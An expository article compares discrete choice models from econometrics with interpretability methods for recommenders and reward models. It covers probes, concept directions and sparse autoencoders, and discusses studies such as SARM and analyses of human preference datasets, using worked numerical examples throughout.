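# Testing whether the internal features of preference-predicting models match structured accounts of human choice

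## Choice models, latent classes and the learned models compared with them

Discrete choice analysis is a branch of econometrics that studies how people choose one option from a finite set, such as a train over a bus or one medical treatment over another. Its models describe a choice by the named attributes of the options, the weights people put on those attributes, and how the weights vary from person to person. A description with these parts is a structured account of preference. The weights determine the trade-offs a person will accept, such as how much more she will pay to arrive sooner.

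Machine learning has produced other models of the same choices. A recommender predicts which film, product or article a user will pick, and a reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. These systems learn their own internal vectors from large records of past choices, without being given a list of weights. Researchers now search those vectors for features, meaning directions or units whose activation seems to stand for one property of an option or a person. A feature that researchers label "price-sensitive user" may track price sensitivity, or it may instead track the user's age or the hour at which she shops, if these correlate with price sensitivity in the training data. To tell which, researchers need to know what the econometric account contains and what the learned model computes.

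### From utility to the logit formula

The starting point is the random utility model. Person $n$ gives each option $j$ a total value

$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}$$

and chooses the option with the highest total. The systematic part $V_{nj}$ depends on attributes the analyst can see, usually as a weighted sum. For a train journey, $V_{nj} = \beta_{price}\,price_j + \beta_{time}\,time_j$. The random part $\varepsilon_{nj}$ covers everything else.

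Psychologists and economists have differed over what "random" means here. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden, who built the modern theory in the early 1970s, treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options.

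If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that a person chooses option $i$ takes a simple form, the multinomial logit:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\sigma V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma V_j}}$$

$\sigma$ is larger when the noise is smaller. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the person always chooses the option with the highest $V$, like the consumer in economics textbooks. Only the product of $\sigma$ and the weights affects choices, so analysts normally set $\sigma$ to 1, and the estimated weights then include the scale. They then find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

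Suppose a fast train saves ten minutes over a slow one and costs ten euros more. A traveller has a price weight of −0.2 per euro and a time weight of −0.1 per minute. The extra fare lowers the fast train's systematic utility by 2 and the saved time raises it by 1, leaving it 1 below the slow train's. The formula gives $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, a 27% chance that the traveller takes the fast train.

A well-known weakness of the logit is that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends on those two options alone, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the railway adds a second fast train with the same fare and speed, each fast train must have the same odds against the slow one as the original fast train had. The combined probability of choosing a fast train therefore rises from 27% to 42%, although the second train offers the traveller nothing new. The Academy credits Gerard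 Debreu with pointing out the problem in 1960, and several later models were developed largely to relax this property.

### People who differ

The example above assumes that everyone has the same weights as one traveller, which is rarely realistic. Lasting differences between people in the weights they put on attributes are called preference heterogeneity, and there are two standard ways to model them.

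The mixed logit lets the weights follow a continuous distribution over the population. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, writes the probability of a person's whole sequence of choices as

$$P_n = \int K_n(\beta)\, f(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta$$

where $K_n(\beta)$ is the product of the logit probabilities of the choices person $n$ made, computed as if her weights were $\beta$, and $f$ is the distribution of weights. The integral has no closed form, so software approximates it by averaging over many random draws. What comes out is an estimate of $\theta$, the shape of the distribution (its means and spreads). Nobody's individual weights appear in it.

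The analyst has to choose that shape in advance. A normal distribution always gives some people a positive price weight, which implies that they prefer higher prices. A lognormal prevents this but, as Train notes, has a thick tail that gives a share of the population implausibly large weights. Choice Modelling Academy's *Mixed Logit* (2025), a set of teaching slides, warns that too many applications use the normal by default.

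McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. This generality is in a way a reason to use mixed logit, but it also limits what comparing a learned model with econometric theory can show. Finding that a recommender behaves like *some* mixed logit establishes little more than that it behaves like a random utility model. The comparison is informative only after the analyst has fixed the attributes and restricted the distribution of weights. The theorem doesn't help with this because, as Train says, it proves that a suitable distribution exists without showing how to find it.

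The latent class logit replaces the continuous distribution by a small number of groups. Class $c$ has its own weights $\beta_c$ and holds a share $s_c$ of the population, and

$$P_n = \sum_c s_c\, K_n(\beta_c)$$

The classes are latent because no one observes which class each person belongs to. Train counts the latent class model as a mixed logit with a discrete distribution, while other authors use "latent class" and "mixed logit" as names for different models.

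Now let the train travellers fall into two classes with the same dislike of time spent travelling and different feelings about money:

| Class | Share of people | Price weight (per euro) | Time weight (per minute) | Chance of taking the fast train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-sensitive | 60% | −0.2 | −0.1 | 27% |
| Price-tolerant | 40% | −0.05 | −0.1 | 62% |

Across the population, 41% take the fast train. That is 0.6 × 27% plus 0.4 × 62%.

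A pattern like this appears in real data. Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* fits two classes of about equal size to Swiss travellers' choices between public transport routes. The classes have similar time weights, −0.098 and −0.074 per minute, but their cost weights, −0.534 and −0.096, differ by a factor of more than five.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that person $n$ belongs to class $c$, given her past choices, as $s_c K_n(\beta_c)/P_n$. A traveller with no known history has a 40% chance of being price-tolerant. This rises to 61% after one fast trip and 89% after three under the same conditions. The chance that she takes the fast train a fourth time is then 58%, compared with 41% for a traveller with no known history. Updating on a person's own history before forecasting her next choice is called posterior prediction, and it is the econometric method closest to what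 a recommender does.

Even at 89%, the traveller's class is only probable, which analysts often forget. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, object that analysts name classes after the kind of people likely to be in them and then drop the "likely". They also object that each class has a single set of tastes, so two classes that differ mainly in cost sensitivity must divide people's other tastes along the same line. Suppose some patients choosing a treatment do not care about side effects, and these patients are spread over both cost classes. Both classes will then appear to care about side effects, and the results will not show the indifferent patients. This problem can affect both the econometric benchmark and a "type of user" that a researcher finds inside a recommender.

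### Willingness to pay

Weights are hard to compare between models because their size depends on the noise. Willingness to pay removes the difficulty. It is the price increase that exactly offsets an improvement in an attribute, leaving $V$ unchanged. Setting $\beta_a \Delta a + \beta_{price} \Delta price = 0$ and solving for one unit of improvement gives

$$WTP_a = -\frac{\beta_a}{\beta_{price}}$$

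Since $\sigma$ multiplies both weights, it cancels in their ratio. In the example, a minute saved has a weight of +0.1 for every traveller, so it is worth 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 euros to the price-sensitive class and 0.1/0.05 = 2 euros to the price-tolerant one. The same division on the Swiss estimates gives about 0.18 and 0.77 per minute in the currency of the fares, again roughly a fourfold gap.

The mean value of a minute over the population is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 euros. Averaging the price weights first gives −0.14, and the value of a minute then comes out at only 0.1/0.14, or about 0.71 euros. A thousand travellers who each save a minute would together pay 1,100 euros for it, but this shortcut puts the total at about 714 euros, roughly a third too low. The error arises because the price weight is in the denominator, where small values have a large effect on the ratio.

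Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, show that when the weights vary continuously, willingness to pay may have no finite mean, depending on the distribution the analyst picks for the cost weight. The choice of distribution also matters in less extreme cases. Choice Modelling Academy's *Working in willingness-to-pay (WTP) space* (2025) fits two mixed logits to the same travel choices, one with a lognormal distribution on the weights and the other with it directly on the valuations. The two models would be mathematically identical if the weights were fixed, but with random weights the mean value of time is 40.19 in the first and 22.34 in the second, purely because the distributional assumptions differ. The first model fits somewhat better, but a researcher comparing a neural network with an econometric value of time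 would still have to say which assumption that value depends on.

Latent classes avoid most of this because each class has one ratio. Wu and Daziano (2023) say in *On Assignment to Classes in Latent Class Logit Models* that the model is popular partly because willingness to pay is easy to derive from it.

### What recommenders and reward models compute

A recommender takes in a log of users' behavior, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and minutes watched, often with some description of the items. It scores each candidate item, and the service shows the user the items with the highest scores. In the classic design, the model stores a vector $u_n$ for each user, called the user embedding, and a vector $v_j$ for each item, and the score is their inner product $u_n \cdot v_j$. Many newer designs compute the user's vector from her recent history with a neural network but still score items by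 the inner product. Training adjusts the vectors until the items a user chose score above the items she did not choose. One common training objective exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all items. This is the multinomial logit formula, with $u_n \cdot v_j$ in place of $V_{nj}$.

The user embedding therefore corresponds to a person's weights and the item vector to the attributes, but only in form. In a choice experiment, the analyst specifies the attributes, sets the prices, and knows which options each respondent saw. A recommender learns both vectors in training, and their coordinates have no names. Price may not be included at all, and the log often omits the items a user looked at but didn't choose. Tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary,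 are meant to supply the missing names.

A reward model is a language model modified to score a response to a prompt with a single number instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response a person preferred. They then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

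Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model to connect scores to preferences. In the form in which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The middle expression is the multinomial logit with two options. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the expression on the right, which depends only on the difference in scores. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward model's formula a binary logit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same Bradley–Terry formula as an econometrician would, by starting from random scores for the two responses and making particular assumptions about their distribution.

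Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the response the person preferred. If two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first and 1.31 if she preferred the second. Adding 100 to both scores would not change these values, because $P$ depends only on the difference between the scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

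Although the mathematics is shared, a reward model's output falls well short of a structured account because it has no named attributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) states the ideal as $r \approx w^{\top} z$, a weighted sum of the dimensions people care about, but notes that the training objective contains only the label. The model has to infer which dimensions decided a comparison, and how much each one counted, from statistical patterns over many similar examples. The standard Bradley–Terry formula also leaves out differences between the people who supply the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the absence of these annotator effects among the formula's assumptions, along with transitive preferences and a single scalar reward, and adds that real data often violate them.

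The train travellers show the effect of that omission. When all of them compare the fast and the slow train, 41% prefer the fast one. A reward model that fits this comparison perfectly will score the fast train 0.36 below the slow one, since $\ln(0.41/0.59) \approx -0.36$. The true gap is −1 in one class and +0.5 in the other. The fitted gap falls between these values, at a point that depends on how many people from each class were asked. Rawat argues more generally, in terms of social choice, that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference and that the score reflects an aggregation rule that comes from the sampling, the label model and the loss.

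Some designs lie between the two traditions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a frozen language encoder to turn each context and action into a fixed vector $\phi$, and models utility as a weighted sum $\theta^{\top}\phi$ inside a Bradley–Terry likelihood. This has almost the same mathematical form as the econometrician's model. But the coordinates of $\phi$ are whatever the encoder learned, so the weights in $\theta$ have no obvious meaning, and the method uses a language model to describe preference dimensions in words.

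### Three senses of matching

A claim that a learned model matches a structured account can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

The weakest claim is that the predictions agree, which can happen even when parts of a model are wrong. In a famous success of choice modelling, McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) opened around San Francisco, and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once the trains were running, but these errors barely changed the forecast of BART's share.

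The two-class example behaves in the same way. A single logit with the average weights, −0.14 for price and −0.1 for time, predicts that 40% of travellers take the fast train. This is close to the true share of 41%, even though the single logit has no classes and puts the wrong value on a minute of travel time. If the extra fare rises from ten euros to twenty, the single logit predicts 14%, while the true share is 23%.

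A stronger claim is that the model's internal vectors encode the quantities in the structured account. For example, a simple regression might recover each traveller's latent class from the user embeddings of a ticket-selling recommender. That would be informative, but the recommender might not use this information to score tickets. The embeddings might encode each traveller's home station, and price-sensitive travellers might live along certain lines. The regression would then succeed even if the recommender ranked tickets by their popularity at each station and did not use price sensitivity at all.

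The strongest claim is that the model uses those quantities to produce its predictions. Testing it means changing the model's internal features and comparing the effect with the one the structured account predicts. If some part of the embedding acts as the price weight, then changing it from the equivalent of −0.2 to the equivalent of −0.05, with everything else fixed, should raise the predicted chance of the fast train from 27% to 62% and leave predictions for trains with equal fares unchanged. A feature does not act as the price weight if changing it moves predictions in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount, or also moves them for equal-fare trains.

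When the aim is a forecast, agreement in prediction is arguably enough, since econometricians ask no more of their own models. McFadden's theory does not require travellers to carry a number like −0.2 in their heads, and the Academy notes that economists have generally cared more about aggregate outcomes than about individual choices as such. Requiring a neural network to *use* a price weight would then hold it to a stricter standard than the people whose choices it predicts. This argument is much weaker once a researcher has called a feature a taste, because that is a claim about the model's internals, which agreement in outputs cannot support by itself. How far choice data could distinguish one set of internals from another is a separate difficulty.

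### Validity as choice modellers use the word

Choice modellers have long faced a version of this problem. They want to know how much people truly value things like cleaner rivers, but there is no market where they can observe this. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues set out three kinds of validity for such work, following a framework by Bishop and Boyle.

Content validity concerns whether the whole procedure, including the questions, attributes, sampling and descriptions of the options, was suited to eliciting real preferences. Judging it takes experience and a fair amount of subjective opinion. For a recommender, the corresponding concern is whether the logged data could reveal those preferences. If every user saw the same prices, the model could not have learned a price weight from the log, so there is reason to doubt any feature labeled as one.

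Estimates have construct validity if they behave as the thing they are supposed to measure should behave. Mariel and colleagues regard a significantly negative weight on price as probably the most crucial check for any choice survey, because an insignificant or positive weight would seriously invalidate the results. People with lower incomes should also react more strongly to cost, and more of a good thing should never be worth less, so willingness to pay for protecting 1,000 species should be at least as high as for 100, and for 100 at least as high as for 10. These expectations come from economic theory. Failing to meet expectations based on earlier studies is less damaging, since a different population may want different things. Agreement between two methods is also evidence of validity (convergent validity), but it is limited because two surveys can share the same bias, as can two recommenders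 trained on the same log.

Researchers assess criterion validity by comparing the estimate with a benchmark they already trust, ideally market prices or, failing that, results from an experiment in which people spend real money. They often can't do this for environmental goods because no such benchmark exists.

Validity is distinct from reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same answer. Mariel and colleagues compare a measurement that is reliable but not valid to an archer whose arrows land close together but well away from the bullseye. Similarly, a feature that reappears every time an engineer retrains a recommender is reliable, but its label may still be wrong. Researchers who study learned models can simulate choices from preferences they specify and train a model on those choices. The specified preferences then give them the criterion for testing validity that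 environmental economists usually lack.

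## How features are read out of recommenders and reward models

Researchers look for features inside learned models mainly with linear probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders. For a linear probe or a concept direction, the researcher first picks a property, such as price sensitivity or politeness, and then looks for it in the model. A sparse autoencoder produces a set of features first, and the researcher then has to work out what each one stands for.

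All three start from vectors that the model computes. In a recommender, these are the user embeddings and item vectors. A reward model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at each of its layers. In one common model size, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The model normally computes the score from the last layer's vector for the final token.

### Linear probes

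The regression imagined earlier, which recovers each traveller's latent class from the user embeddings of a ticket recommender, is a linear probe. It estimates the probability that a traveller is price-sensitive as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is her embedding, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on travellers of known class. The probe is itself a two-option logit, with the coordinates of the embedding in the place of attributes.

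A probe that reads thousands of coordinates can fit a small training set by chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which applies probes to language models' reasoning, guards against this by penalising large weights and by testing each probe on questions outside its training set. It splits the data by question because vectors from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so a probe trained on part of a chain would have an unfair advantage on the rest. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probes for dimensions taken from theory and, in one of its tests, holds out an entire type of scenario each time, so that the probe cannot rely on familiar backgrounds. The equivalent for the ticket recommender would be to hold out whole stations, so that a probe that had only learned which stations price-sensitive travellers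 use would fail.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. If 60% of travellers are price-sensitive, a probe that always answers "price-sensitive" is right 60% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore reports the share of the remaining headroom that the probe gains:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{acc - maj}{1 - maj}$$

Here $acc$ is the probe's accuracy on held-out cases and $maj$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A probe that classifies 80% of the travellers correctly has a recovery of 0.2/0.4, or one half.

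A good probe result shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the vector. It doesn't show how much weight the recommender's own score gives that information, because $w$ contains the probe's weights.

### Concept directions

A concept direction needs no fitting. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, asked a language model to write pairs of responses that differ in one named concept, such as confidence or formatting. They passed the texts through a reward model and subtracted the average vector of the low-concept responses from that of the high-concept ones:

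$$c = \bar{h}_{high} - \bar{h}_{low}$$

Projecting a new response's vector onto $c$ measures how much of the concept the response contains. The cosine between $c$ and the direction in which the reward increases measures how far the model rewards the concept. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The subtraction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the confident responses are also shorter, the "confidence" direction will partly represent brevity.

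Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction. In the library of eleven concepts that Eldagla and colleagues built, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. A rough count of the independent directions among the eleven concepts gave only 3.48. Econometricians call this problem collinearity. If two attributes always rise and fall together, as when every faster train is also more expensive by the same proportion, researchers cannot tell from people's choices which attribute they care about. Similarly, a reward that seems to depend on "safety" could equally well be attributed to "values".

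### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept directions can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of directions from a large collection of vectors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of activations $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

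$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$$

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is the amount of it in this particular vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and multiplies the total by $\lambda$.

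To see what the penalty does, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector to rebuild is (1.2, 1.6). Activations of 1.2 and 1.6 on the first two directions rebuild it exactly, and so does an activation of 2 on the third alone. The activations sum to 2.8 in the first solution and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the description with one feature. The penalty works only if all directions have the same length, because otherwise the network could lower it by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

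The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best activation on the third direction is 1.9 instead of 2, because lowering it by 0.1 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. A common alternative, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty term.

The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can give more detail, but it can also cause a general feature to stop activating on cases that a specific one covers. For example, a "women's clothing" feature may not activate on dresses because the dictionary also has a "dresses" feature. Researchers call this absorption. It would make a weight on "women's clothing" misleading, since the weight would apply only to women's clothing other than dresses. A Matryoshka autoencoder is designed to prevent absorption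 by requiring the first few features to rebuild the vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The basic loss does not refer to people's choices or to words. The features are named in a separate step. Normally, another language model reads the texts or items that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also tests the names given to features. The features are measured on pairs of responses, and a language model proposes five descriptions of each one as possible names. A second model then judges, from the description alone, which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's activations. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if its best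 description has a statistically significant correlation after a correction for testing many features. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description can pass and still fit its feature loosely. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point for looking at the data.

*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids part of the problem by naming some features in advance. It trains selected coordinates of a similar network to track chosen attributes, such as length and confidence. It uses rewritten responses, some longer and some shorter than the original, to determine which direction of the length coordinate means "longer".

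### From a feature to a weight in the score

In an ordinary reward model the score is a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates, $r = w_r^{\top}h$, possibly plus a constant. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) treats $w_r$ as the natural axis for every question about what a reward model rewards. Replacing $h$ by its reconstruction gives

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w_r^{\top} d_i) + \text{constant}$$

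The weight of feature $i$ is therefore $w_r^{\top}d_i$, which is large when the feature's direction points the same way as $w_r$. The result is approximate because the autoencoder never rebuilds $h$ perfectly, and the part it misses may also affect the score.

This shortcut fails for features from a middle layer, because later layers transform the vector before the model computes a score. Researchers can instead remove the feature and record how the score changes. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early study of a reward model with about seven billion parameters, removing a feature that activated on "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Testing all 32,000 features of the layer would have been slow, so the study used a linear approximation to pick 300 and removed only those, one at a time. A middle-layer feature's effect can vary from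 text to text, so it has no single weight. Features in *SparseRM* also have no single weight, because it passes 256 feature readings through a small neural network instead of adding them up.

Recommenders that score items by an inner product are simpler, and they give something that a reward model does not. If an item's vector is approximately $\sum_i f_i d_i + b_d$, then user $n$'s score for it is approximately

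$$\sum_i f_i\,(u_n^{\top}d_i) + u_n^{\top}b_d$$

The last term is the same for every item, so it does not affect the ranking. The weight on feature $i$ is $u_n^{\top}d_i$, which differs from user to user, as in a mixed logit. If one direction represented price, its weight might be −0.2 for a price-sensitive traveller and −0.05 for a price-tolerant one.

### SARM: a reward model with the autoencoder inside

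Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the weighted sum exact by building the autoencoder into the reward model, a design they call SARM. They first train a TopK autoencoder on middle-layer vectors from a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of general web text. They take only the vector at the end of each sentence because they want features that describe a whole passage rather than single words. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

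They then discard the layers above the middle one and attach a list of weights to the features, so that the score is

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

with $z_i$ for the activation of feature $i$. Training on about 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, sets the weights. It also adjusts the language model's lower layers, while the encoder stays frozen. The same encoder therefore receives somewhat different vectors after this training, and a feature's meaning may shift. For this reason it matters that Zhang and colleagues named the features afterwards, by having GPT-4o read texts that activated them in the finished model.

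Some of the features and weights they report are:

| Name | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| General advice | +0.000763 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

The signs are as one would hope, but the feature names fit less well than they appear to in the table. One sentence that activates "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions. A sentence about making code reusable is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so the two features overlap.

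The size of the weights is also hard to interpret. A feature with a weight of 0.0008 would need an activation of 1,250 to raise the score by 1, which would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues do not give typical activations, so a reader cannot tell which of these features affects the score most.

On RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, the larger SARM (4.3 billion parameters) scored 73.6, while a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The learned dictionary therefore helps prediction, and forcing the reward to be a sum of features does not lower performance on this benchmark. Neither result shows whether the features are named correctly, because the benchmark doesn't use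 the names.

SARM is a reward model designed so that its features can be read directly, and every score is a sum over those features. Zhang and colleagues also show that rescaling the weight of a safety feature shifts the scores of safe responses. But SARM's features may not resemble those of a conventional reward model trained on the same pairs.

### What's In My Human Feedback?: features of the data

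Movva and colleagues use the same tool on something else. They take seven collections of human preferences between responses:

- LMArena, votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots
- Community Alignment, a survey in five countries
- HH-RLHF, comparisons of how helpful and harmless responses are
- PRISM, conversations on value-laden and controversial topics
- Reddit, comments ranked by upvotes
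- PKU-SafeRLHF, comparisons that focus on safety
- the preference mixture used to train the Tulu 3 language models

They remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics, and convert each response into a vector with a general-purpose text embedding model from OpenAI. For each pair, they subtract one response's vector from the other's. They then use a separate autoencoder for each dataset to describe the differences with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A positive activation means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative one means the second does. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features get a description that passes the fidelity test.

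Only at this point do the human choices come in. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit the regression

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit for the fact that people often like longer answers.

To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues also predict choices from all the features together and compare the result with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the relevant quantity is the gain over 0.5. For the five datasets on which they concentrate, the figures are:

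| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of features | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for only 32 features, but the share varies widely. On HH-RLHF, much of the signal is lost before the autoencoder is applied. A logistic regression on the full text embeddings reaches an AUC of only 0.647, about half of the reward model's gain. Some of the missing signal probably lies in how the response fits the prompt, because adding interactions between the two raises the AUC to 0.674.

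The features show, first of all, what each dataset can measure. A dataset cannot show whether people care about a quality if its responses never differ in it. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, and the features concern content, such as practical steps versus changes of mindset.

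Preferences also differ between the datasets, so a reward model trained on a mixture of them learns from contradictory votes. On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

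In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues looked at the responses, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators probably disliked answers that strayed from the question. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Although the coefficient describes these votes accurately, it is a poor guide to votes on questions where sustainability matters.

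Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and their explanations independently support many of the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The features describe how responses differ, and the regression describes how people voted on those differences. Neither shows what a reward model represents internally. The embedding model and the autoencoder were both trained without the votes, and the reward model is used only as a benchmark for prediction. A reward model trained on LMArena might represent refusals differently, or respond to something that usually accompanies them.

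Movva and colleagues tested how the data affect a trained model's behaviour. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the anti-refusal feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. These votes clearly shape what the reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't show how the model represents it. *BiasReducer* addresses that question more directly, because it decomposes differences between a reward model's internal vectors.

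### Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems: features of items

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) examine the internals of a recommender they trained on Amazon ratings of fashion products. ("Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.) The recommender is a matrix factorisation model, a classic design that represents each user and each item with one vector. Each vector has 20 coordinates, and the catalogue has 182,207 items after pruning. The model has no further layers, so these vectors are the only internals to read.

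Alfasi and colleagues treat every rating in the training data as a positive signal, so a shopper who gave a coat one star counts as having chosen it, just like one who gave it five. The vectors can therefore reflect which products attract the same customers, but not whether those customers were pleased.

A Matryoshka autoencoder then decomposes the item vectors into 50 features. Its loss combines the reconstruction error at ten dictionary sizes, two sparsity penalties, and a term that keeps user-item scores computed from the reconstructed vectors close to the original scores. Claude Opus 4.5 names each feature from the titles and categories of the 25 items that activate it most.

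The first 22 features mostly get labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which could describe almost any item in a fashion catalogue. The next 14 lean somewhat towards products for one gender. Only the last 14 get specific labels, including types of women's clothing and footwear. Alfasi and colleagues see this as evidence that the recommender's vectors contain a hierarchy from general to specific.

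The naming procedure could have produced part of that pattern. Its instructions require a more specific label whenever a broad one resembles an earlier label, so if the features were named in order, later ones would have received narrower names anyway. However, a monosemanticity score that ignores the names also suggests that later features are narrower. The score is the average similarity between the item vectors that activate a feature, with more weight on stronger activations. It is lowest for the earliest features, at 0.076, and highest among the later ones, at 0.201.

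Even 0.201 is low on a scale where identical directions score 1, and the score does not always agree with the labels. The feature with the lowest score has a consistent label, women's apparel, but the items that activate it lie far apart in the recommender's space. A sensible label is therefore not proof that the model has the corresponding category.

It is also uncertain how much information about users' tastes there was to find. With the rebuilt vectors, about one in 830 of the top-ten recommendations was an item that the user had rated in the held-out data. Alfasi and colleagues attribute this to how few products each person rates. They show that the Matryoshka autoencoder and an ordinary one produce similar recommendations, but they give no corresponding accuracy for the original recommender, so the reader cannot tell how much predictive information the decomposition lost.

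*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha et al., 2025) decomposes the user and item vectors from a matrix factorisation of MovieLens ratings into 22 features. For the comedy, horror and science fiction features, the 50 films with the highest activations all belonged to the matching genre, but for a crime feature only 52% did. Another feature tracked popularity, which is hard to place in a structured account of preference because it summarises people's past choices rather than describing the film.

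### A list of weighted features beside a logit's coefficients

These methods can produce output that looks much like the main table of a choice study, with names in one column and weights in the next. The table below compares these methods with a latent class logit of the train journeys.

| | Latent class logit | Zhang and colleagues | Movva and colleagues | Alfasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
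| Source of the features | Attributes that the analyst defines | Interior of a reward model | Differences between responses in the data | Interior of a recommender |
| Weights | One per attribute and class | One per feature | One per feature, from separate regressions | Not reported |
| Uncertainty of the weights | Standard errors | Not reported | Significance tests | Not reported |
| Price | Yes | No | No | No |
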